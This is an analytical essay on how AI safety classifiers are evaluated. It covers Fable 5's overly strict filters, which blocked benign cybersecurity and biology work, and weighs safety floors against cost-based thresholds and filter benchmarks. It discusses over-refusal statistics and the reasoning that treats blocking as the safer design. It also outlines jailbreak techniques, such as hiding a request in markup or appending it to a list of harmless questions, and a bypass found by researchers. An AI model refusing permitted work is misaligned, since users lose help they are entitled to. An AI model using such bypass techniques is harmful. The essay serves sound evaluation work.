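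Users soon complained about Fable 5's safeguards. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said the model rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. It also reported that Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the filters were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that independent testers also struggled to evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

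On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure also reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more.

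Anthropic explains such false alarms as a deliberate "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign uses such as secure coding and debugging. It does not intend to block benign uses, but the safety margin can still block some of them, and Suiche's request for secure code would be an example.

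On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards by rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in more detail, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People asking about laboratory results, symptoms or coursework should see most of the benefit. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that users had reported benign requests tripping the safeguards in the preceding weeks, with some sessions stopping mid-task.

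Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and looser cybersecurity ones. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, which Anthropic attributed partly to a change in what it permits. Users can now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this permission covers only source code. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source.

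### Fewer fallbacks and the missing half of the comparison

At each step Anthropic published something about both kinds of error, but the two halves seldom match.

| Date | Change | Effect on benign requests | Evidence on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad classifiers | Fallback in under 5% of all sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty |
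| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in coding, no figure | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Classifier still "generally" triggers |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives | Top of the scale on Anthropic's own test |

The 99% figure covers a single technique, so it isn't a detection rate for harmful requests in general. The bug bounty result doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

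The August figure is the hardest to interpret. Fallbacks can fall by 85% because the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, or because its maker raised the threshold or changed the definition of harmful. In an invented example, a launch filter receives 100 harmful biology requests and 10,000 benign ones, and three different changes each cut its fallbacks by 85%.

| | At launch | Better classifier | Higher threshold | Changed policy |
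|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | 99 | 99 | 80 | 59 |
| Benign requests blocked, of 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,266 | 1,285 | 1,306 |
| Total fallbacks | 9,099 | 1,365 | 1,365 | 1,365 |
| Share of harmful requests missed | 1% | 1% | 20% | 41% |

In the last column, the developer has reclassified 40 of the 100 harmful requests as acceptable. Under the new definition only 60 are harmful and the filter misses one of them, so the developer can truthfully report a miss rate of 1.7%. No rate can show whether the change reduced safety or corrected an overly strict rule, because that depends on what the 40 requests are.

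Anthropic's own account suggests a mixture. The company retrained the classifier and says it became better at subtle distinctions, but it also rewrote the rules, and its diagram shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. A real improvement is plausible, since a filter that blocks nearly all of biology has a lot of room to improve. But the claim would have been much easier to check if Anthropic had also reported the miss rate on a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the change.

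The September release came closer. Anthropic reported that the new classifiers saturated a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, which left no room to measure improvement. It also reported separate block rates for vulnerability searches in source code and in compiled programs, so readers can see the effect of the policy change. The system card compares false positives with those of Fable 5 at launch. That baseline matters because the July classifier had raised false positives, so a 60% cut from the July level would be a smaller cut from the June level.

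Average rates can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose that 3% of sessions involve biology and all of them fall back, while 1.5% of the other sessions do. The overall rate is about 4.5%, under the advertised 5%, even though biologists meet a fallback in every biology session. The 85% reduction could be just as uneven. If 850 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks came from students and patients and 150 from virologists, Anthropic could reach 85% by removing every fallback for students and patients and none for virologists. Given what the company says about professional research, the real pattern may be close to this.

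Refusal rates measured on the model alone don't include the effect of production safeguards. At launch, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on sensitive topics. The September system card reports a rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 when developers use it without added instructions. Anthropic ran those tests without its production safeguards, so the classifiers that sent biologists to another model had no effect on that figure.

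Outside tests can fill some of these gaps, but they become outdated quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is an unreviewed test of how often the classifier blocked harmless academic questions. It cautions that its rates describe the classifier only at the time of testing, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

### Who sets the floor

A safety floor depends on the judgment of whoever sets it, and everyone who could set one has an interest in the result. Developers benefit from a floor that their own products pass. Buyers are harmed by false refusals, while most victims of a biological attack would be strangers to them, so buyers would probably set the floor too low. Regulators can represent those strangers, but they don't bear the harm of false refusals and may set the floor too high.

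In the June suspension, Anthropic and the government judged the Amazon finding very differently. Anthropic regarded it as minor, because the technique reached only behaviour inside the safety margin and weaker public models could produce the same results. The government responded with export controls. Part of the difficulty, as Anthropic points out, is that the industry has no agreed way to grade how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared scale would help, although it would grade the products of the companies drafting it.

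MLPerf avoids most of this trouble because MLCommons publishes the targets before companies submit results. Safety floors could work the same way. The evaluator would have to set both the percentage and the definition of harm in advance, since a developer can meet almost any percentage by narrowing the definition.

### How a small sample blurs the limit

A floor looks like a sharp line, but tests can only estimate which side of it a system is on. Suppose the rule is that a system passes the 1% floor if it releases at most one harmful output in 100 harmful requests. A system with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, passes with this probability:

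- 0.98^100 + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99 ≈ 0.13 + 0.27 = 0.40

If ten such systems were tested, about four would pass. The buyer would then choose among them by price or false refusals, without any further check on safety. Systems A and C both pass under this rule, but the 95% upper bounds on their true rates are about 3% and 4.7%, so we can't conclude that either meets the floor.

A stricter evaluator could require the upper bound to be below 1%, which takes about 300 harmful requests with no releases. But a system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time. With 2,000 requests, the evaluator can allow up to 12 releases, and the same system passes about 79% of the time. Anyone who publishes a floor should therefore also publish the number of test requests and the pass rule.

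### The price of the last error

The deeper objection is that a floor treats nearly identical systems very differently. With a limit of 1% on unsafe releases, an evaluator discards a system at 1.1% however good, cheap and fast it is, and gives a system at 0.1% no credit over one at 0.9%. This implies that preventing an unsafe release is worth any sacrifice on the other measures just above the limit, but worth nothing just below it.

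Across the four groups of requests, tightening the limit from 10% to 2% prevents 8 unsafe releases but causes 790 more false refusals, or about 99 for each release prevented. Tightening it from 2% to zero prevents 2 more releases but causes another 8,900 false refusals, or 4,450 each. Choosing 2% therefore implies that preventing one unsafe release is worth at least 99 false refusals but not 4,450. A limit of zero has to be met however many false refusals it causes. If the last group had contained a million benign requests, the filter would have had to block them all to stop the same two releases.

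Defenders of safety floors have a good argument when a single error could kill thousands of people. Nobody can reliably quantify the harm of a pandemic, so the result of any calculation that needs a figure for it depends on its author's guess. A floor requires only the judgment that the harm is vastly worse than a refusal. Fable 5's refusals also did comparatively little harm, because most affected users still got an answer from Opus 4.8. Thousands of weaker answers to biology questions may be justified if they stop one person from building a weapon.

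That argument is strong for biological weapons and much weaker for routine debugging, where a filter usually prevents less harm and often interrupts work. Filters can also block useful biology research. Anthropic itself believes that AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, so some of the blocked requests may have been steps towards a treatment.

Catastrophic harm also needs a different kind of limit, because a determined attacker can try again. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on the failure rate per request captures little of that risk. The floor would have to limit the chance that any attempt succeeds, across all the attempts attackers have the resources to make, and account for the chance that monitoring catches them first. Anthropic takes a similar view of universal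 jailbreaks, which it hopes will take enough time and resources to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

Even here, the weight given to unsafe releases is finite. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so the only way to guarantee no unsafe releases was to keep Fable 5 off the market. By releasing it, the company accepted some risk of serious harm in return for the model's benefits, without stating how much weight it gave that risk.

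## The case for putting a price on every error

On the pricing view, Anthropic should have stated how many wrongly blocked biology questions it would tolerate to prevent one dangerous answer from Fable 5. Anyone who chooses between imperfect systems trades one kind of error for another at some rate, so evaluators should state that rate, use it to weight each system's errors, and prefer the system with the lowest total. Small differences between systems then have small effects on the result, whereas a safety floor can reject one system and pass another that is only slightly safer.

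### The expected cost of one request

The calculation uses the base rate π, the unsafe release rate u and the false refusal rate f. It also uses the price U of one unsafe release, the price F of one false refusal, and the average cost c of handling a request, including any human review.

- expected cost per request = π × u × U + (1 − π) × f × F + c

The first term is the probability that a request is harmful, times the probability that the system then releases a harmful output, times the price of that release. The second term is the equivalent product for benign requests and false refusals. An evaluator can add terms for poor answers or waiting time.

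Suppose a false refusal costs $1 and an unsafe release costs $250. For System B, the invented system with the looser filter, unsafe releases cost 0.01 × 0.05 × $250 = 12.5 cents per request, false refusals cost about 1 cent and handling costs 2 cents. The total is about 15.5 cents per request, or $1,549 for 10,000 requests. In the table, the price of a false refusal stays at $1 while the price of an unsafe release varies.

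| Price of an unsafe release | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,190 | $549 | $849 | $1,349 |
| $250 | $1,190 | $1,549 | $1,049 | $2,349 |
| $1,000 | $1,190 | $5,299 | $1,799 | $6,099 |

B is cheapest when the price is set at $50, C when it is $250 and A when it is $1,000. D is never cheapest because the table includes no price for poor answers. D gives 490 more acceptable answers than B for an extra $800, or about $1.63 each. It is the better choice of the two if turning a poor answer into an acceptable one is worth more than that and users don't mind waiting another 18 seconds. Someone who prices a false refusal at $1 could choose D only if they think a poor answer does more damage than no answer.

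The base rate has to be the one the system will encounter in use. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) distinguishes this rate from the proportions in the training and test data, which can be very different. In one standard collection of DNA sequences, the two classes are equally common, while in actual DNA the ratio is closer to 1 to 20. Safety tests have the same problem because they overrepresent harmful prompts.

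### When to withhold an answer

The same prices determine what a filter should do with a single output. Let p be the probability that the output is harmful.

- Releasing it has an expected cost of p × U.
- Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because withholding does damage only if the output was harmless.
- Withholding is therefore cheaper when p × U > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + U).

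If a false refusal (F) costs $1 and an unsafe release (U) costs $250, the filter should withhold anything with more than a 1 in 251 chance of harm, or about 0.4%. The threshold is this low because an unsafe release costs 250 times as much as a false refusal. The rule assumes that p, the estimated chance of harm, is accurate.

The threshold falls further if refusals do less damage. If flagged requests go to a good fallback model, so that the user loses only 10 cents' worth of help, the threshold drops to 0.04%. A company with a good fallback can therefore justify a much stricter filter, which may be part of why Anthropic paired its broad classifiers with Opus 4.8.

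The rule also replaces the limit α in the Neyman-Pearson method. In the earlier example, a filter sorts requests into four groups, in which 86%, 13%, 1% and 0.02% of requests are harmful. With a threshold of 0.4%, the filter blocks the first three groups and releases the last. The rule would still release the last group if it grew to a million benign requests, whereas a floor of zero would block it.

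This kind of rule goes back to Chow's work on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a machine that can decline to classify a case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also credits Chow with the version that assigns one loss to a wrong classification and another to abstaining. In that version, the machine should abstain whenever the expected loss from classifying a case exceeds the loss from abstaining.

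Chow's fixed price for abstaining suits escalation because a reviewer's time costs the same whether or not the output is harmful. If a review costs E and reviewers never make mistakes, the system should release an output when p is below E/U, withhold it when p is above 1 − E/F, and escalate it when p is in between. For example, if a review costs $1, a false refusal $5 and an unsafe release $1,000, the system should escalate every output for which p is between 0.1% and 80%.

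If a false refusal costs no more than a review, refusing a request is always cheaper than sending it to a reviewer, so no request is worth escalating. This casts doubt on System C's win in the table, where a false refusal and a review each cost $1. Refusing all 500 requests that C escalated would cause at most 496 false refusals. These would cost at most $496, slightly less than the $500 for reviewers, and users would not have to wait for a review. C won at $250 only because no other system in the table refused all of those requests.

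### The price implied by a choice

A buyer who can't put a price on each error can work backwards from a choice between systems. Choosing A over B adds 891 false refusals and avoids 5 unsafe releases, and the two systems cost the same to run. The choice makes sense only if avoiding one unsafe release is worth at least about 178 extra false refusals (891 ÷ 5). A buyer who values the two errors at exactly that ratio should withhold any output with more than about a 0.56% chance of harm.

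This break-even figure depends heavily on the base rate of harmful requests. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, B releases an average of 0.5 harmful outputs per 10,000 requests, while A falsely refuses 899 more benign requests than B. A now makes about 1,800 extra false refusals for each harmful release it avoids, although neither system's error rates have changed. A bank whose chatbot rarely receives harmful requests could therefore choose B, while the operator of a public chatbot that receives more of them could choose A, even if both agree on how bad each error is.

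The figure is also subject to the test's sampling error. If A's true release rate were 3%, which its test can't rule out, A would avoid only 2 of B's 5 releases, with about 446 false refusals for each one avoided.

Comparing B with C gives a dollar price for avoiding an unsafe release. C's reviewers cost $500 and prevent 4 unsafe releases, or $125 each, with no extra false refusals. That price leaves out the 500 half-hour waits. If each wait costs the user $1, the price doubles to $250.

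Choosing a statistic can also determine how much each error counts. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, gives equal weight to one percentage point of each error. If 1% of requests are unsafe, then in 10,000 requests one point of the unsafe release rate is one release, while one point of the false refusal rate is 99 refusals. Anyone who picks a system by maximising J therefore treats one unsafe release as equivalent to 99 false refusals, or to 999 if only 0.1% of requests are unsafe.

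In RefusalBench, Grok 4.20 scores higher on J than the stricter Claude Sonnet 4.6. But if we count every dual-use prompt a model failed to refuse as an unsafe release and assume a 1% base rate, Sonnet is the better choice for anyone who considers one unsafe release worse than about 160 false refusals.

### Cost curves

An evaluator who doesn't want to impose one price can show the results for all of them. Drummond and Holte's cost curves do this by combining the base rate and the two prices into one number between 0 and 1:

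- x = πU ÷ (πU + (1 − π)F)

Most of the potential cost comes from false refusals when x is low and from unsafe releases when x is high. The vertical axis shows the expected cost of errors as a share of the cost of getting every case wrong. This share is u × x + f × (1 − x), so each system is a straight line from its false refusal rate, f, on the left to its unsafe release rate, u, on the right.

A's line falls from 10% to zero and B's rises from 1% to 5%. They cross at x ≈ 0.64, and B is cheaper to the left of that point and A to the right. The crossing point represents every combination of base rate and prices at which A and B cost the same. For example, they cost the same when an unsafe release is priced at 178 false refusals and the base rate is 1%, or at about 1,800 false refusals when the base rate is 0.1%.

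A cost curve also shows when a filter is worse than no filter. If the model would otherwise answer every harmful request, the line for no filter runs from zero to 100%. Filter A is above that line when x is less than about 0.09. At a 1% base rate, A therefore does more harm than good if an unsafe release is less than about 10 times as bad as a false refusal.

Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published experiment that tested classifiers on sonar data at four cost ratios. At two of the four, putting every case in the same class would have had a lower misclassification cost than using any of the trained classifiers. Researchers can easily miss this in a table of results.

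The main drawback of cost curves for buyers is that they show the relative costs of errors but omit the cost of running the system. C looks better than B at almost every point because the curves don't include the cost of its reviewers.

### Decision curves in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when a test produces both missed diseases and unnecessary treatment. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method that has since become common in medical journals. It compares a test with the simple alternatives of treating everybody and treating nobody, across a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

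- net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the test detects, specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, and prevalence is the base rate of the disease. The weight w is the odds at the threshold probability. For example, a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold the same way as the release rule above, with the loss from treating a healthy patient in place of F and the profit from treating an ill one in place of U.

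Vickers and colleagues imagine a test for high-grade prostate cancer in a group of men, 10% of whom have it. The test detects 40% of the cancers and clears 90% of the other men. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.03, which is equivalent to finding 3 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 5%, which suits a patient who is more worried about cancer, the test has a net benefit of about 0.035 and giving everyone a biopsy has one of about 0.053, so such a patient should skip the test and have the biopsy.

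For a filter, w is F/U. The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 requests, which is the number of harmful outputs stopped minus w times the number of false refusals. A system that releases everything has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | False refusals worth one release | A | B | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.0 | 94.9 | 90.1 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 50.3 |
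| 1% | 99 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −10.0 | 84.0 | −1,000 |

A buyer can use this table without knowing an exact price. Anyone sure that an unsafe release is less than 100 times as bad as a false refusal should choose B. The method needs only the ratio of the two prices. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to an older formula by Peirce, which assigns a profit to each true detection and a loss to each false alarm. The paper notes that in most applications nobody can measure either amount.

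Decision curves work best when people agree on a range of reasonable thresholds. Vickers and colleagues stop their prostate example at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk of cancer before accepting a biopsy. Evaluators of AI filters have no such agreed range, and reasonable people could probably disagree about the threshold by a factor of a hundred.

### Scores that set their own exchange rates

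Some rankings calculate exchange rates from the data instead of asking anyone for a price. An early example is the Dynascore, which Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, created for a public ranking of language models. It combined accuracy with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. To find an exchange rate between memory and accuracy, for example, they took these steps:

1. Rank the models by accuracy.
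2. For each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in memory saved by the difference in accuracy, ignoring the sign.
3. Average the results.

The Dynascore converts every measure into points of accuracy and takes a weighted average, with half the weight on accuracy by default. For example, if the average trade-off is 0.5 GB of memory per point of accuracy, saving 1 GB is worth 2 points.

These exchange rates depend on which models developers happened to submit, and they can change whenever somebody adds another. Near-ties are a particular problem because a single pair could dominate the average. In the ranking for hate-speech detection, the models T5 and BERT differed by 0.01 points on the main performance measure and by about 7 GB of memory, which implies a rate of 725 GB per point. Ma and colleagues therefore ignore extremely small differences in performance, but they acknowledge that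 moving the cutoff can change the rankings.

In their results on sentiment analysis, a program that always guessed the most common label ranked above FastText, a small, fast model that was 17 points more accurate. The fairness and robustness tests check whether a model's answers change when somebody alters names, pronouns or spelling. The program gets 100% on both because, like a system that refuses everything, it ignores its input.

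A more recent score combines safety with capability. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, tested 26 language models on 57 safety datasets, some of which check for overreaction to benign prompts. They objected to averaging the two scores because a model could then make up for poor safety with high capability. Instead, they measure how far a model is from a perfect result on both. If x is safety and y is capability, each between 0 and 1, then:

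- score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) ÷ 2)

A model with perfect safety and no capability scores 0.29, compared with 0.5 under a simple average. Two models with the same average can also score differently. A model with 0.75 on both safety and capability scores 0.75, while one with 0.95 on safety and 0.55 on capability scores 0.68.

This favours balance, but the relative weight it gives safety changes from model to model. For a model scoring 0.95 on safety and 0.55 on capability, a small gain in capability is worth about nine times as much as an equal gain in safety. If the developer let safety fall to 0.90 and raised capability to 0.56, the score would rise slightly, even though the model would fail twice as much of the safety test. Probably few buyers would accept that trade if asked directly. The safety score also pools harmful answers with overreactions to benign prompts, so it weights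 these errors against each other in a way readers can't see.

### Harms that resist pricing

The strongest objection to pricing every error comes from catastrophes. Drummond and Holte assume that all costs are finite. If the price of an unsafe release is infinite, the threshold is zero and the filter must withhold everything. All systems that could release a harmful output also have an infinite expected cost, so the formula can't rank them.

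A huge finite price isn't much easier to use. Suppose releasing instructions for a biological weapon is a million times as bad as a false refusal. The filter should then withhold any output with more than a one-in-a-million chance of containing them. By the 3/n rule, showing that a group of outputs is below that level would take about three million independent test cases without a failure. The price would also be a guess, as defenders of safety floors point out.

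Evaluators can avoid some of this by giving each kind of harm its own rate and price. They may not need exact prices. If B's five releases included a workable recipe for a nerve agent, no sensible estimate would put the average harm below 178 false refusals, and A would win at any plausible price. But this only helps when the break-even figure is low. For the gravest harms, a hard limit seems better, with prices for everything else. *Reporting Cost, Latency, and Failure Together* recommends applying hard limits before weighing trade-offs, so that low cost can't offset a critical safety failure.

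### Who bears each cost

Drummond and Holte cite work by Hilden and Glasziou, who found that in medicine the costs of errors can also differ from patient to patient. A doctor can handle this by discussing the threshold with each patient, who bears the consequences of a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy.

The costs of unsafe releases and false refusals usually fall on different people, and the company that sets the threshold bears only part of each, through lost customers and lawsuits. If it prices an unsafe release at its own expected loss of $100 when the total harm is $10,000, its risk threshold will be about a hundred times too high, even if its arithmetic is correct. A declared price should therefore state whose losses it includes.

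Adding up refusals can also hide how they are distributed. A's 891 extra refusals might affect 891 people once each, or 9 researchers 99 times each. The formula treats both cases as equal, but most people can rephrase a question once, while the researchers would have to find another tool. The evaluator could give repeated refusals a higher price, though this would require data on individual users.

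### Small changes in the weights

Critics of combined scores point out that small changes in the weights can reorder the systems. In Ma and colleagues' sentiment ranking, FastText rose from last place to third when they shifted weight towards speed and memory. *Reporting Cost, Latency, and Failure Together* makes the same point about weights and adds that a single score can hide the priorities behind it.

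Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022) applied the Dynascore to search systems in *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*. With half the weight on accuracy and a quarter each on cost and latency, ColBERTv2's medium setting beat its small setting by 19.127 to 19.118. When they raised the weight on cost to 40% and lowered the others, the small setting came first. With almost no weight on cost, running ColBERTv2 on an expensive graphics processor became worthwhile.

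A small change in price that makes two systems swap places matters less to a buyer than to a vendor who wants to advertise first place, because the two systems must have nearly the same total cost. If a false refusal costs $1, B and C have the same total cost when an unsafe release costs $125. A buyer who uses that figure and picks B when the true price is $130 loses $20 on a total of more than $900. But a buyer who picks B on the assumption that a release costs $50, when it really costs $1,000, ends up with a total of $5,299, compared with $1,190 for A. Evaluators should therefore publish the break-even prices, so that buyers can see whether their uncertainty affects the choice.

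### Declining to name a price

Choosing a filter's threshold involves a judgment about how many refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer, because each threshold is right only for some values of that number. Many people will still find it distasteful or arbitrary to set the number at 178, but declining to state one doesn't avoid the judgment. Vickers and colleagues make the same point about medical tests. If a model estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 40% and nobody knows whether that is high enough for a biopsy, the estimate can't inform the decision.

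Leaving the price unstated also makes inconsistency harder to notice. Suppose a company runs two products, each with the traffic in the four-group example. A cautious team limits unsafe releases to zero, and a relaxed team limits them to 10%.

| | Unsafe releases | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One product at 0%, the other at 10% | 10 | 10,110 |
| Both products at 2% | 4 | 2,000 |

If harms and refusals are equally serious in both products, the company could reduce both kinds of error by using one exchange rate throughout.

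If a company states publicly that one unsafe release is as bad as 20 false refusals, outsiders can argue with that figure and check whether the company's thresholds match it. They can do this even if the company chose the figure to suit the system it already wants to sell.

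## The case for publishing the whole set of trade-offs

Outsiders who disagree with how heavily a company weighs an unsafe release can redo its calculation only if they also know the error rates, running costs and delays. Some evaluators conclude they should publish all of these measures and leave the choice to the reader. They don't know whether the reader runs a hospital or a games company, and the two will weigh a missed threat, a false refusal and a two-second wait differently. These evaluators mark only the dominated systems, which no reader has a reason to choose.

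With the four invented systems, such an evaluator would publish the table and stop, because none of them dominates another.

### HELM and cost-controlled tests of agents

An early large example is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, which Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2022. According to *Reporting Cost, Latency, and Failure Together*, HELM measured calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency alongside accuracy on the same tasks, and documented the gaps in its coverage.

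Its successor for safety, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), partly returned to a single number. In 2024 it ranked 24 models by their average score on five benchmarks. Only one of the five, XSTest, checks for false refusals, and it also contains harmful prompts, so false refusals affect less than a fifth of the average. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the three benchmarks that consist entirely of harmful prompts.

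The separate scores are more informative. On ordinary harmful prompts in one benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku (0.849 against 0.913, where 1 is safest). When the researchers added automated jailbreaks to the prompts, GPT-4o mini scored much higher than Claude 3 Haiku (0.765 against 0.625).

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about agents, which are systems that let a model take a series of actions, such as running code, to finish a task. It argues that evaluators should control for cost when they compare agents, because developers can raise accuracy by allowing repeated attempts. If an agent solves a task half the time and can check whether its answer works, allowing five attempts raises its success rate to 97% (1 − 0.5^5) at up to five times the cost. A table that reports only accuracy would show the improvement but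 not the added cost. More recently, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) has drawn on research into another measure, the reliability of agents.

### How BELLS-O compares filters

BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, comes close to what supporters of this view want. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers and reports each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, latency and price without combining them. Some are dedicated filters trained to recognise harmful text or attacks, and the others are general models, such as GPT-5.2, given a one-line instruction to label a text as harmful or not.

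Only some of the systems took all four tests.

| Task | Harmful items | Benign items | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting harmful requests | 1,100 | 300 | 24 |
| Spotting harmful answers | 1,000 | 300 | 23 |
| Spotting jailbreaks (four datasets) | 17,104 | 1,945 | 19 |
| Spotting prompt injections (two datasets) | 462 | 1,766 | 19 |

The harmful requests cover 11 categories, such as self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons, with 100 prompts in each. Waibl and colleagues wrote some themselves, took others from existing collections and generated the rest with another developer's uncensored version of a model from the company Mistral. In their first trial, a small Mistral model, Ministral 3B, had a detection rate of 97%, well ahead of the other systems. The researchers suspected that it was recognising the style of a related model, so they had an unrelated model reword the generated prompts.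 Ministral's rate fell to 94%, while no other system's rate changed materially.

Almost every system was run five times on the first two tasks, and accuracy barely changed between runs. The limited number of prompts is a larger source of uncertainty. For example, the filter Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests, with a 95% interval from 93.4% to 96.1%, and running the same prompts again can't narrow that interval. A filter that flags none of the 300 benign prompts could still have an underlying false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. The jailbreak and prompt-injection results come from a single run.

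BELLS-O tests filters without a model behind them, so a harmful request that a filter misses is not yet an unsafe release.

### Why dedicated filters did well on direct requests

The table gives results for a selection of the systems that screened harmful requests.

| System | Type | Detection rate (95% interval) | False-positive rate | Mean latency | Cents per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
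| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | Dedicated | 94.9% (93.4–96.1) | 0.0% | 0.19 s | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% (91.9–94.9) | 0.3% | 0.72 s | 6.4 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% (91.2–94.3) | 1.7% | 0.43 s | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 92.1% (90.3–93.5) | 0.9% | 1.42 s | 39 |
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 89.6% (87.7–91.3) | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% (87.6–91.2) | 0.3% | 1.04 s | 49 |
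| ShieldGemma 2B | Dedicated | 18.3% (16.1–20.7) | 0.0% | 0.03 s | 2.1 |

The best dedicated filters and the best general models caught about the same share. The requests are direct and fall into familiar categories, which is what makers train dedicated filters on. A small model seems to be enough for that job, and small models are fast. The median dedicated filter was about five times as fast as the median general model. Part of that gap arises because many of the dedicated filters ran on the researchers' rented hardware and their times exclude network delay. Among systems that answered over a network, the dedicated filters were still about three times as fast.

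Neither type is clearly cheaper. Qwen3Guard costs twice as much as gpt-oss-120b when it handles one request at a time. When Waibl and colleagues ran it in batches of 512, on a processor with a lower hourly rate, its cost fell to about 0.4 cents per 1,000 requests, a fifteenth of gpt-oss-120b's. But each request in a batch waits for the whole batch to finish, so a buyer can't get both that price and the 0.19-second latency.

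All 300 benign prompts are plainly harmless, so the false-positive rates would probably be higher for a biologist or a security researcher, whose ordinary questions look more like harmful prompts.

### Why general models did better on most jailbreaks

General models had a higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets. The table gives averages across the datasets for six systems.

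| System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Mean latency | Cents per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | 105 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 s | 94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 84.6% | 14.1% | 0.66 s | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | 11 |
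| PIGuard | Dedicated | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | 7 |

According to Waibl and colleagues, the difference arises because dedicated detectors react to the form of an attack, while general models can often work out what the user wants. One technique hides a request in computer markup. When the researchers disguised 100 benign requests this way, PIGuard flagged all of them and GPT-5.4 flagged 25. Another technique puts a harmful question at the end of a list of harmless ones, so the text looks innocent. PIGuard caught 5.6% of these attacks and GPT-5.4 caught 91.1%.

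The exception is a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice, where the dedicated detectors had the higher median. The detectors' makers may have trained on similar prompts, but the results don't establish this. The dataset has no verified benign prompts, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

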